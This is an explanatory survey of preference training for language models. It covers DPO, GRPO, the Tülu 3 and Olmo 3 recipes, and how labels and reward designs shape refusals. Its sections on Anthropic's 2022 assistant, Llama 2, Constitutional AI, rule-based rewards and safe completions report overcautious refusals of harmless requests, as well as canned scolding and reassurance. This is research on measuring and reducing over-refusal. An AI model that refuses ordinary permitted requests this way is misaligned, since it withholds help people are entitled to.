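Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO was better at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and it matched or beat PPO at summarizing and at single-turn dialogue. These tests of their own method, on small models and narrow tasks, show that DPO is a workable substitute for PPO, but not which method produces a better general assistant at a larger scale. Lambert recalls a fierce debate over that question, and now treats DPO as one of several interchangeable optimizers within a longer process of repeated feedback and training.

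There are reasons to expect PPO and DPO to differ. PPO samples answers from the current policy, so if the policy starts opening every reply with a compliment, the reward model scores those replies. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which may contain no such replies and so give it no examples for correcting the habit. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) calls the general problem distributional shift, meaning that the policy trains on answers it would be unlikely to write itself. DPO also needs a labelled pair for every prompt, whereas InstructGPT's reward model could score answers to more than 31,000 customer prompts that nobody had labelled.

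Lambert's *Preference Data* recommends comparing answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. Song describes two other remedies. A developer can give less weight to pairs that the current model is unlikely to produce, or repeatedly sample new answers, label them and run DPO again. Repeated sampling brings back some of the work that DPO was designed to avoid, and low-quality samples can make training unstable.

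### Tülu 3 and the case for weak examples

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Tülu 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 made the preference pairs for DPO. Strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one, and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0.

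Geng and colleagues suspected that the chosen answers did not need to be so good. They replaced them with answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, a model about as capable as the one being trained, and took the rejected answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They always used the larger model's answer as the chosen one, without having a judge compare the two. The average score was 63.4, slightly higher than with the original data. When GPT-4o judged these pairs afterwards, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time.

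Geng and colleagues call this idea delta learning. The difference between the two answers in a pair can improve a model even if neither answer is better than what the model already writes. Two weak models share many faults, and subtracting one from the other cancels many of them. For a simple classifier, they prove that training on the difference between a weak teacher and a weaker one usually improves a student that is already better than both. The proof relies on the classifier having many dimensions, which makes the teachers' errors unlikely to line up with the student's.

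A smaller experiment shows how this can change a default. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Geng and colleagues trained copies of it on answers with two or three headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings chosen over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings chosen over three | 1.1 |
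| DPO, three headings chosen over three | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO moved it in the direction that separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones, far past anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. Raters who slightly prefer more formatting could therefore end up with a model that uses far more of it than any answer they saw. In most datasets, other differences between the answers would weaken this effect.

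Geng and colleagues found that the size of the quality gap also matters, using 21 datasets that paired answers from Qwen models of different sizes. Larger gaps gave better results until the difference reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, where the gains levelled off. The exceptions were the datasets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, which made the student worse. The log-probabilities of both answers fell during training, as in likelihood displacement. The researchers suspect that training was suppressing good behaviour, because both answers were much better than the student's own.

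### Olmo 3's data

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) applied Tülu 3's methods to OLMo 2 and extended the final reinforcement learning stage. OLMo 2's successor, Olmo 3, is a family of models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage, and Ai2 released the training data, code and intermediate models. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The percentages in the table are the share of prompts that came from three safety datasets.

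| Stage | Think 32B | Safety share | Instruct | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | 2,253,916 | 3.8% | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Preference pairs | 200,000 | 5.9% | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | 104,869 | 0% | 171,950 | 0% |

Other AI models wrote most of the SFT answers. For Think, two Chinese reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote much of the reasoning. Ai2 removed examples that mentioned other developers' models, as well as reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or what Ettinger and colleagues call "Chinese political values". Ai2 therefore screened for at least some expressed values before any preference training. It started Instruct's SFT from the Think model that had already been through SFT, which improved benchmark results without making answers noticeably longer.

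No rater judged Think's preference pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter development model on the chosen answers alone lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B scored 83.2 on the same tests. DPO on the full pairs instead raised the development model's score to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues think that the model had already imitated better examples during SFT and had little more to gain from imitation.

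For Olmo 3 Instruct, the Olmo 3 team added preference pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The first version did no better than the old OLMo 2 data (an average score of 55.4 against 55.5), apparently because all the models supplying answers were so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. The team then always included answers from weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one, which raised the average to 57.4. Pairs ranked by model size gave 57.6 on their own, and combining the two kinds gave 60.4.

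Both kinds of pair favoured longer answers, because larger models write more and AI judges tend to prefer length. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. To make the model more concise by default, Ai2 filtered the pairs for ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, keeping only those whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some scores, especially in mathematics, but staff almost always preferred the more concise model in informal "vibe tests". After reinforcement learning, the concise model also scored better than the wordier one.

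The loss corrects for length as well. Olmo 3 uses a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

loss = −log σ((β/|chosen|)·log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − (β/|rejected|)·log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Here |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths in tokens. Ai2 set β to 5, which is not directly comparable with the 0.1 in the ordinary DPO example above because this version divides β by the response's length. The result is 5/50 = 0.1 for a 50-token answer and 5/5,000 = 0.001 for a 5,000-token piece of reasoning.

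Scores on AlpacaEval (a chat test) and ZebraLogic (a set of logic puzzles) stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) were still rising. Ai2 therefore tuned the size of the dataset, and its final choice was a compromise between different kinds of behaviour.

### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

Olmo 3's last stage builds on GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of eight answers. A program scores them, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If two of the eight answers to a maths problem are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answers then have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each token in an answer according to the answer's advantage,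 with limits on each update like those in PPO. The group average replaces PPO's value function, so there is one less network to train.

Among several changes to standard GRPO, Ai2 stopped dividing the advantages by the spread of scores within the group. With the division, a single correct answer out of eight has an advantage of 2.65, whereas each correct answer in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Without it, the figures are 0.875 and 0.5, so very hard and very easy questions have less influence. If all eight answers get the same score, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the program replaces it with another.

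Ai2 also removed the KL penalty, so no term in the objective held the policy near the DPO model from which this stage began. Ettinger and colleagues say that this did not cause over-optimization or unstable training, although the policy gradually drifted from its starting point. The InstructGPT team had found that a penalty of zero gave poor results, but their reward came entirely from a learned model, while most of Olmo 3's came from checks that are harder to exploit. These checks covered maths, code and instructions such as "start each sentence with the letter g".

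This stage still involved preferences, because Qwen3 32B scored the answers to general chat prompts, which made up about a fifth of Think's prompts and 29% of Instruct's. When the researchers trained only on instructions with checkable constraints, the model got better at meeting the constraints, but its AlpacaEval score fell. Including the chat prompts preserved its chat quality.

### Scores after each stage

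The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter models. The "longer RL" column shows Olmo 3.1 Think, which Ai2 trained by continuing the same reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. In AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares answers, with a correction for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions with checkable constraints.

| Test | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
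|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| MMLU, knowledge | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| IFEval, instructions | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
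| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO raised the chat scores most clearly, by 27.5 points for Instruct and 9.5 for Think. Reinforcement learning then reversed some of that gain, and after the longer run Think's chat score was exactly what it had been after SFT. A later training stage can evidently undo gains from preference training, even when a judge of chat quality supplies part of the reward.

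DPO also improved reasoning, which people don't usually think of as a matter of preference. Ettinger and colleagues tested DPO and reinforcement learning separately and together on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, with one run of each. The average score was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with both. These results don't show how DPO compares with PPO, because the two stages learned from different data and different rewards.

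DPO raised the safety score by 0.5 points for Think and lowered it by 3.2 for Instruct, and changed it by less than two points in either direction for the 7-billion-parameter versions. The two larger models were already 27 points apart after SFT. Since Instruct started from Think's SFT model, most of that difference must come from the second round of SFT or from answering without written reasoning. Preference pairs therefore did little to set the overall level of caution in this recipe, even though a tenth of Instruct's pairs had safety prompts.

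The longer run of reinforcement learning raised Think's safety score from 68.8 to 83.6 without using any prompts from the safety datasets. The cause is unclear, but it may be something such as Qwen3's scoring of chat answers or better instruction-following. We also can't tell from a single score whether the model refused more requests overall or got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

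### What people still judge

According to the published recipe, no person compared the two answers in any of Olmo 3's preference pairs. Users of a public chatbot did write the 30,248 WildChat prompts among Instruct's pairs, and Ai2's staff chose the mix of topics and the limits on length. The staff also tried out finished candidate models, and their preferences influenced which one Ai2 released but were not used as labels.

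Cost is one reason for the change. Lambert's example of a smaller contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000, roughly fifty times what GPT-4o's scoring cost for Tülu 3, and the data arrives over about six weeks. Song says human raters also often disagree too much about complex reasoning and code to provide a reliable signal. AI judges have their own biases. They tend to favour longer answers, the answer they see first, and answers from their own model family. To reduce these biases, developers can swap the order of the answers, correct for length or use judges from several families. In Olmo 3, Qwen3 32B wrote many of the chosen answers and also scored chat during reinforcement learning, so any peculiarity of that model could affect Olmo 3 in both ways.

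Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no open model has come with a full set of human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent public collections of human comparisons are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Lambert thinks the main remaining uses of human data are writing prompts, which determine the topics a model trains on, and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

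Human raters may also have more influence on Olmo 3 than its data suggests. OpenAI and Alibaba presumably used human judgements to train GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, and some of those judgements would have reached Olmo 3 through Qwen3's answers and GPT-4.1's choices. Neither company has published its labels, so outsiders can't trace a particular habit of Olmo 3 back to the people who first preferred it.

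## How labels set refusals, from Anthropic's 2022 assistant to GPT-5

Preference pairs barely changed how cautious Olmo 3 was, but they affected an assistant Anthropic trained in 2022 so strongly that early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to how Anthropic collected its labels. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have since tried other ways of scoring answers to sensitive requests, with different effects on what their models refuse.

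### Two tasks with opposite labels

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked one to continue with. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into doing something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response. Training then treated the less harmful response as the better one.

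This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers later checked a sample of about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

Meta later used the example of a user asking how a Ponzi scheme operates and how the masterminds set it up. (A Ponzi scheme is a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money.) A student, a worried investor or a fraudster might ask this. If the model offered a full explanation and "I can't answer that," a worker in either task would probably pick the explanation, because it is both more helpful and more harmful. The explanation would then become the chosen answer in the helpfulness data and the rejected answer in the harmlessness data.

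The two goals conflicted so much that a reward model trained on only one set of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both sets fixed this, and Bai and colleagues suggest that such a reward model learns to recognise the kind of conversation first and then applies the matching standard. The conflict was weaker in larger models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. With this design, the response to the Ponzi question depends on which kind of conversation the question resembles, and the word "masterminds" might be enough to change the response.

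### Why the assistant became evasive

A model can easily score well on harmlessness by refusing. It only has to recognise that a request is sensitive, and can then reply "I can't answer that" every time, whereas each helpful answer has to be different. Bai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had pushed harmlessness scores to the top of the range in the comparison data, while helpfulness scores could still rise. As a result, the model was hard to provoke into harmful replies but not very useful.

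The labeled data also contained few examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests, because workers continued each conversation from the more harmful response. The researchers wanted the model to explain its objection and perhaps dissuade the user, an approach they called "hostage negotiation". They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised other developers to ask workers to choose the best response instead of the worst. Even so, their final model declined to say who the most beautiful person is, saying it was "just an AI assistant".

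In *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) say that the model became evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. For new comparisons between models, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The assistant's lead in harmlessness over a model trained only for helpfulness then shrank. The researchers had also hired different workers, but think the new instruction was the main cause.

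### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that look dangerous. A person or another model then decides whether each response is a refusal. The XSTest test set includes "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 such prompts, including a harder subset of 1,000. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds longer conversations, including a language lesson in which the model follows several instructions and then refuses a harmless one.

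How often a model wrongly refuses depends heavily on the prompts. Meta found that its Llama 2 chat model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but a much larger share of 210 requests written to look suspicious, such as one for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Meta counted a refusal as wrong only if it came from an irrelevant safety concern, so it didn't count cases where the model said it couldn't join a video call.

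An over-refusal rate also means little without a rate of harmful answers, since a model can bring either to zero by always answering or always refusing. *OR-Bench* therefore includes 600 toxic prompts as a check, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits both failures across several benchmarks and model families.

Partial answers are harder to classify. *OR-Bench* calls refusal "a false binary" because a response can be useful while leaving out the harmful part. Early training methods and tests made little allowance for such responses.

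### Llama 2's separate reward models

Meta also collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, but asked raters on the safety task to choose the safer answer under written guidelines. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that both answers were safe in 47% of the safety pairs, neither was safe in 35%, and only the chosen one was safe in 18%. Meta left out any pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. The safety data therefore had no examples of raters preferring a slightly risky but useful answer to a safe but useless one.

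Meta trained one reward model for each goal, because a single model might struggle with the conflict between them. Each gave an answer a score between 0 and 1, and a rule determined which score to use in reinforcement learning:

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score in all other cases.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below this cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe answers, so the prompt tags mattered a great deal.

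Meta's example answer to the Ponzi question, which explained the fraud and listed the steps for setting it up, scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. A refusal that Meta printed for a different request, about cheating car buyers, scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. Suppose a refusal of the Ponzi question would get the same scores as that refusal. If Meta had tagged the question as risky, the safety scores would apply and the refusal would rank higher, at 0.95 to 0.21. Without the tag, the helpfulness scores would apply because the explanation's safety score is just above the cut-off, and the explanation would rank higher, at 0.98 to 0.20. With the same answers and reward models, the tag would determine whether training favored the refusal or the explanation.

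Meta also tested the effect of adding safety data by keeping about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and raising the number of safety samples from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores improved greatly, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. But false refusals became more common, both on ordinary requests and on the suspicious-looking ones. For example, the model's responses to a request about a dessert called "sex in a pan" became more cautious. The average helpfulness score didn't reflect this change, presumably because such requests are rare in ordinary use.

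### Constitutional AI

Seven months before *Llama 2* appeared, Anthropic had already tried training a model without any human labels for harmlessness. In Constitutional AI, people write a short list of principles, and an AI model applies them. The training has five steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that invites a harmful response.
2. The same model criticises its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrites it. It does this four times.
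3. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two new answers to each harmful prompt, and another model judges which one better fits a random principle. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
5. The developers train a reward model on these AI judgements and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning.

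Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 182,831 AI judgements and 135,296 human ones. Each AI judgement gave the probability that one answer was better than another, rather than just picking one. For the Ponzi question, one answer might list steps for running the fraud, while the other describes how the money moves, says the scheme is illegal and declines to help set one up. If the judging model gives the second answer an 80% chance of being better, the reward model learns to score it log 4, or about 1.4, above the first. Training on simple choices would have widened that gap, and Bai and colleagues found that it gave much worse results.

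The researchers also tried having the judging model write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its probabilities were then all close to 0% or 100%, and the trained assistant gave more extreme responses. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at log 1.5, or about 0.4.

The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers found it less harmful than earlier models that were equally helpful. Part of that advantage may come from the new instruction to prefer less evasive answers. The scores come from comparisons between models, so they don't measure how often the assistant over-refused.

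With too much training, the model developed new stock responses. It scolded users who asked harmful questions, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and thought this helped. Canned refusals and canned reassurances probably both arise because one phrase earns a good score on many different prompts.

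### Rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, argue that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves an AI judge too much discretion. Their method at OpenAI used much narrower rules. It first sorted each request into a category, and the category determined the right type of response: comply, give a brief "hard refusal", or give a more sympathetic "soft refusal" to someone talking about self-harm. A grader model then estimated the probability that each of a list of simple statements about the answer was true. For example, it checked whether the answer contained an apology or judgemental language. The total reward was

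helpfulness reward + Σ wᵢ·φᵢ

where φᵢ is the probability of statement i, or of a combination of statements, and wᵢ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated good and bad answers to each prompt and required the better answer's total to exceed the worse one's by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness reward is 2.0 for explaining a Ponzi scheme and 0.5 for refusing. If the policy calls for a refusal, the rules must favour it by at least 2.5 points. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

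The policy in these experiments allowed historical and contextual discussion of crime but required a hard refusal for advice on committing it. The first half of the Ponzi question seems to fall under allowed discussion, while the second half sounds more like a request for advice. People and the automatic labeller often disagreed about such boundaries. When the labeller marked a prompt as one to answer, people agreed 85% of the time. Once a prompt has been categorised, the rules are fairly clear. For a hard refusal, the ideal answer is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A lecture on the ethics of fraud, much like Llama 2's replies, would lose points for being judgemental.

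Mu and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-4's size. One was trained only for helpfulness, another also learned from human safety labels, and the third used rule-based rewards. The researchers themselves graded the test behind the first two columns of results. They also drew on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, taking 790 prompts that a filter had flagged as unsafe.

| Training | Harmful answers | Over-refusals | Harmful answers, WildChat | Over-refusals, XSTest |
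|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| Human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Training on the human labels produced the safest model, but it refused far more harmless requests. Its over-refusal rate was 15.3% in the researchers' own test and 4.5% on XSTest. The rate was probably higher in their test because it also included flagged WildChat prompts that the researchers had judged acceptable to answer.

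Mu and colleagues combined the two failures into one figure, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the percentage of answers that were not harmful and the percentage of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. On their own test, rule-based rewards scored 97.1 and human labels 91.7. Applying the same formula to the WildChat and XSTest results gives nearly equal scores of 97.7 and 97.6. Rule-based rewards clearly reduced over-refusal, but whether they gave the better overall balance depends on the prompts and on how much a developer minds each kind of failure.

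### Safe completions

Rule-based rewards still depend on first classifying the user's request. OpenAI's public article *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the difficulty with a question about the energy needed to ignite fireworks, which could come from someone planning a holiday display, doing a school project or building explosives. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, fully answered one version of a technical question about fireworks. It flatly refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information.

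The new method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, scores the safety of the answer. In the SFT stage, the model learns to reason about OpenAI's written policy and choose between answering fully, giving safe general information, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that seriously violates the policy gets a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however useful it is. An answer with a minor violation gets a safety score between 0 and 1. An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers something else that serves the user's needs.

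With invented scores, four answers to the Ponzi question might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan for running the fraud | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Overview of how the money moves and why such schemes collapse | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Refusal with a reason and advice on spotting fraud | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

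The overview would probably comply with OpenAI's policy, which allows a broad description of common methods car thieves use. The test is whether an answer would make it materially easier to cause harm. But if a user says they want to commit the crime, the model should decline to give even general information.

Multiplying the scores doesn't set an absolute limit on safety violations, though. An answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety gets a combined score of 0.63, more than the perfectly safe refusal in the table. Training could therefore favour small violations if they make an answer much more useful.

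Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that were otherwise the same, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differs from o3 in many other ways. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts related to illegal activity.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
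|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, an AI grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the matched pair, however, safe completions did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

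The study measures over-refusal only indirectly, by rating the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. Safe completions raised this rating slightly for harmless requests and by more than a point for malicious ones. But a bare refusal scores 1 and an answer that offers useful alternatives scores 3, so a model can raise its rating by declining more helpfully while refusing just as often.

### Written rules or raters' judgement

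All three methods that use AI judges depend on written rules, but developers disagree about how much rules should replace people's judgement. In their paper on Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues argue that written principles make training more transparent, because anyone can read a page of principles but nobody can work out what a model will learn from tens of thousands of labels. They add that a developer can't avoid choosing some principles, even if they remain hidden in the labels.

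Mu and colleagues also argue that raters fall back on their own assumptions when instructions are vague. In one experiment, some raters favoured answers that gave people at risk of self-harm a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people outside the US. Correcting such labels can take a long time, while a change to a rule takes effect at once.

The researchers' first model trained with human labels refused every harmless request in the test. Raters had followed detailed guidelines, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the low-rated answers, so the reward model had few examples of a refusal rated below another answer. Safety comparisons also made up only 1% of its data. The researchers added more examples of bad refusals and retrained the model. The results table above shows the corrected version.

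Human labels also have advantages over rules. Bai and colleagues, in the paper on the first assistant, expected human feedback to be most useful for complex intuitions that people can easily express by choosing an answer but that are hard to turn into rules. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that rules are harder to write for something like the quality of an essay, and suggest using rules for clear requirements and human labels for the rest. When they added their rules to a reward model trained on human safety labels, over-refusals in a smaller model fell by about 16 percentage points.

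AI judges also make mistakes. The largest grader in Mu's study was right about 94% of the time, but the smallest only 44%, and models trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests. Mu and colleagues warn that having less human supervision could magnify a grader's biases, and the Constitutional AI paper says that automation may obscure how decisions are made.

OpenAI's experiment is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim. If a developer has already decided what its model should refuse, precise rules look like the more reliable way to teach it, as long as the grader is good enough. The human raters had the same policy as the grader, so the study compares two ways of teaching a model a policy. The final judges were researchers on the team who knew that policy well.

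Whether the policy itself is right is a separate question. Anthropic's researchers called their choice of the first 16 principles "fairly ad hoc" and thought that a wider group should revise them. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy found most of GPT-5's answers safe, which suggests that the policy broadly fits their idea of safety. But both models they judged had learned from written policies, so their ratings are little evidence of what a model trained on their own preferences would refuse. Public voters tend to dislike refusals and might choose different limits.

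### Practice in 2026

OpenAI still uses a written document, the Model Spec, as the target for its models' behaviour. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses SFT and RLHF to encourage explanations and safer alternatives in place of bare refusals. Its own method adjusts the network's internal activity while the model is running, and aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. If it succeeds, the over-refusal rate will stay the same, but users whose harmless requests are refused will get more useful replies.

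## What raters reward in seven preference datasets

A preference label records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to infer likely reasons from the answers and applied it to seven datasets. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, so their results mostly concern taste, tone and caution.

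The seven datasets draw on very different raters. HH-RLHF contains comparisons that crowdworkers made for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where visitors put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. For PRISM and Community Alignment, recruited participants talked with chatbots about values. The Reddit dataset uses upvotes on human comments as a measure of preference. PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety. In Tülu 3's dataset, GPT-4o scored the answers.

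### From choices to readable features

The method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its content. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct that difference from 32 features, with only about four active for any one pair. This limit encourages each feature to capture one recognisable difference. The feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.
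3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes it in a phrase such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that phrase to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values better than chance.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices.

The regression formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

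where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Including ℓ means that b estimates the feature's effect between answers of equal length.

Movva and colleagues report the effects as changes in win rate. On Chatbot Arena, for example, the effect of refusing is −31 percentage points. If two answers are the same length and only one refuses, the refusal wins roughly 35% of the time and the other answer 65%.

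These features predict choices fairly well. They averaged 0.672 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same labels. They captured 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, possibly because the same kind of answer often received opposite labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, which a single coefficient can't represent.

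Some Community Alignment raters also explained their choices in writing. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The effects are still correlations, so a feature may predict choices without causing them, though a reward model can learn the feature either way.

### What a dataset can measure

If both answers in a pair share a trait, the choice between them doesn't show whether the rater likes it. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values, but they measure different preferences. PRISM sampled answers independently from 21 models, and its pairs differ mainly in tone, style and whether the model engages with subjects such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with "diverse values", so the pairs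 differ more in content, such as luxury or budget travel.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) explains this design with the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, religious users can't express their preference, however many comparisons they make.

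To see how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to represent different values. They analyzed the choices on two dimensions from research on global values, one running from traditional to secular and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their average positions were secular and self-expressive, and the range of those positions covered only 41% of the human scores.

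Sampling more randomly did not reliably help. When four answers were sampled from one model, at least one was traditional in only 15% of sets, and at least one emphasised security in 30%. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Models trained with SFT, DPO or GRPO all learned the less common values much better from such sets than from PRISM's original answers. The team then used this prompting approach to collect 233,319 comparisons. Similarly, a comparison can't show which political stance a rater prefers when both answers take the same one.

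Deliberately varied answers can also create misleading signals. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was often irrelevant to the request. One user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about renewable-powered hosting. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise sustainability even when the user asks about it.

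### Raters with conflicting tastes

The table gives some of the strongest effects in each dataset, in percentage points of win rate with length held constant.

| Dataset | Raised the win rate | Lowered the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
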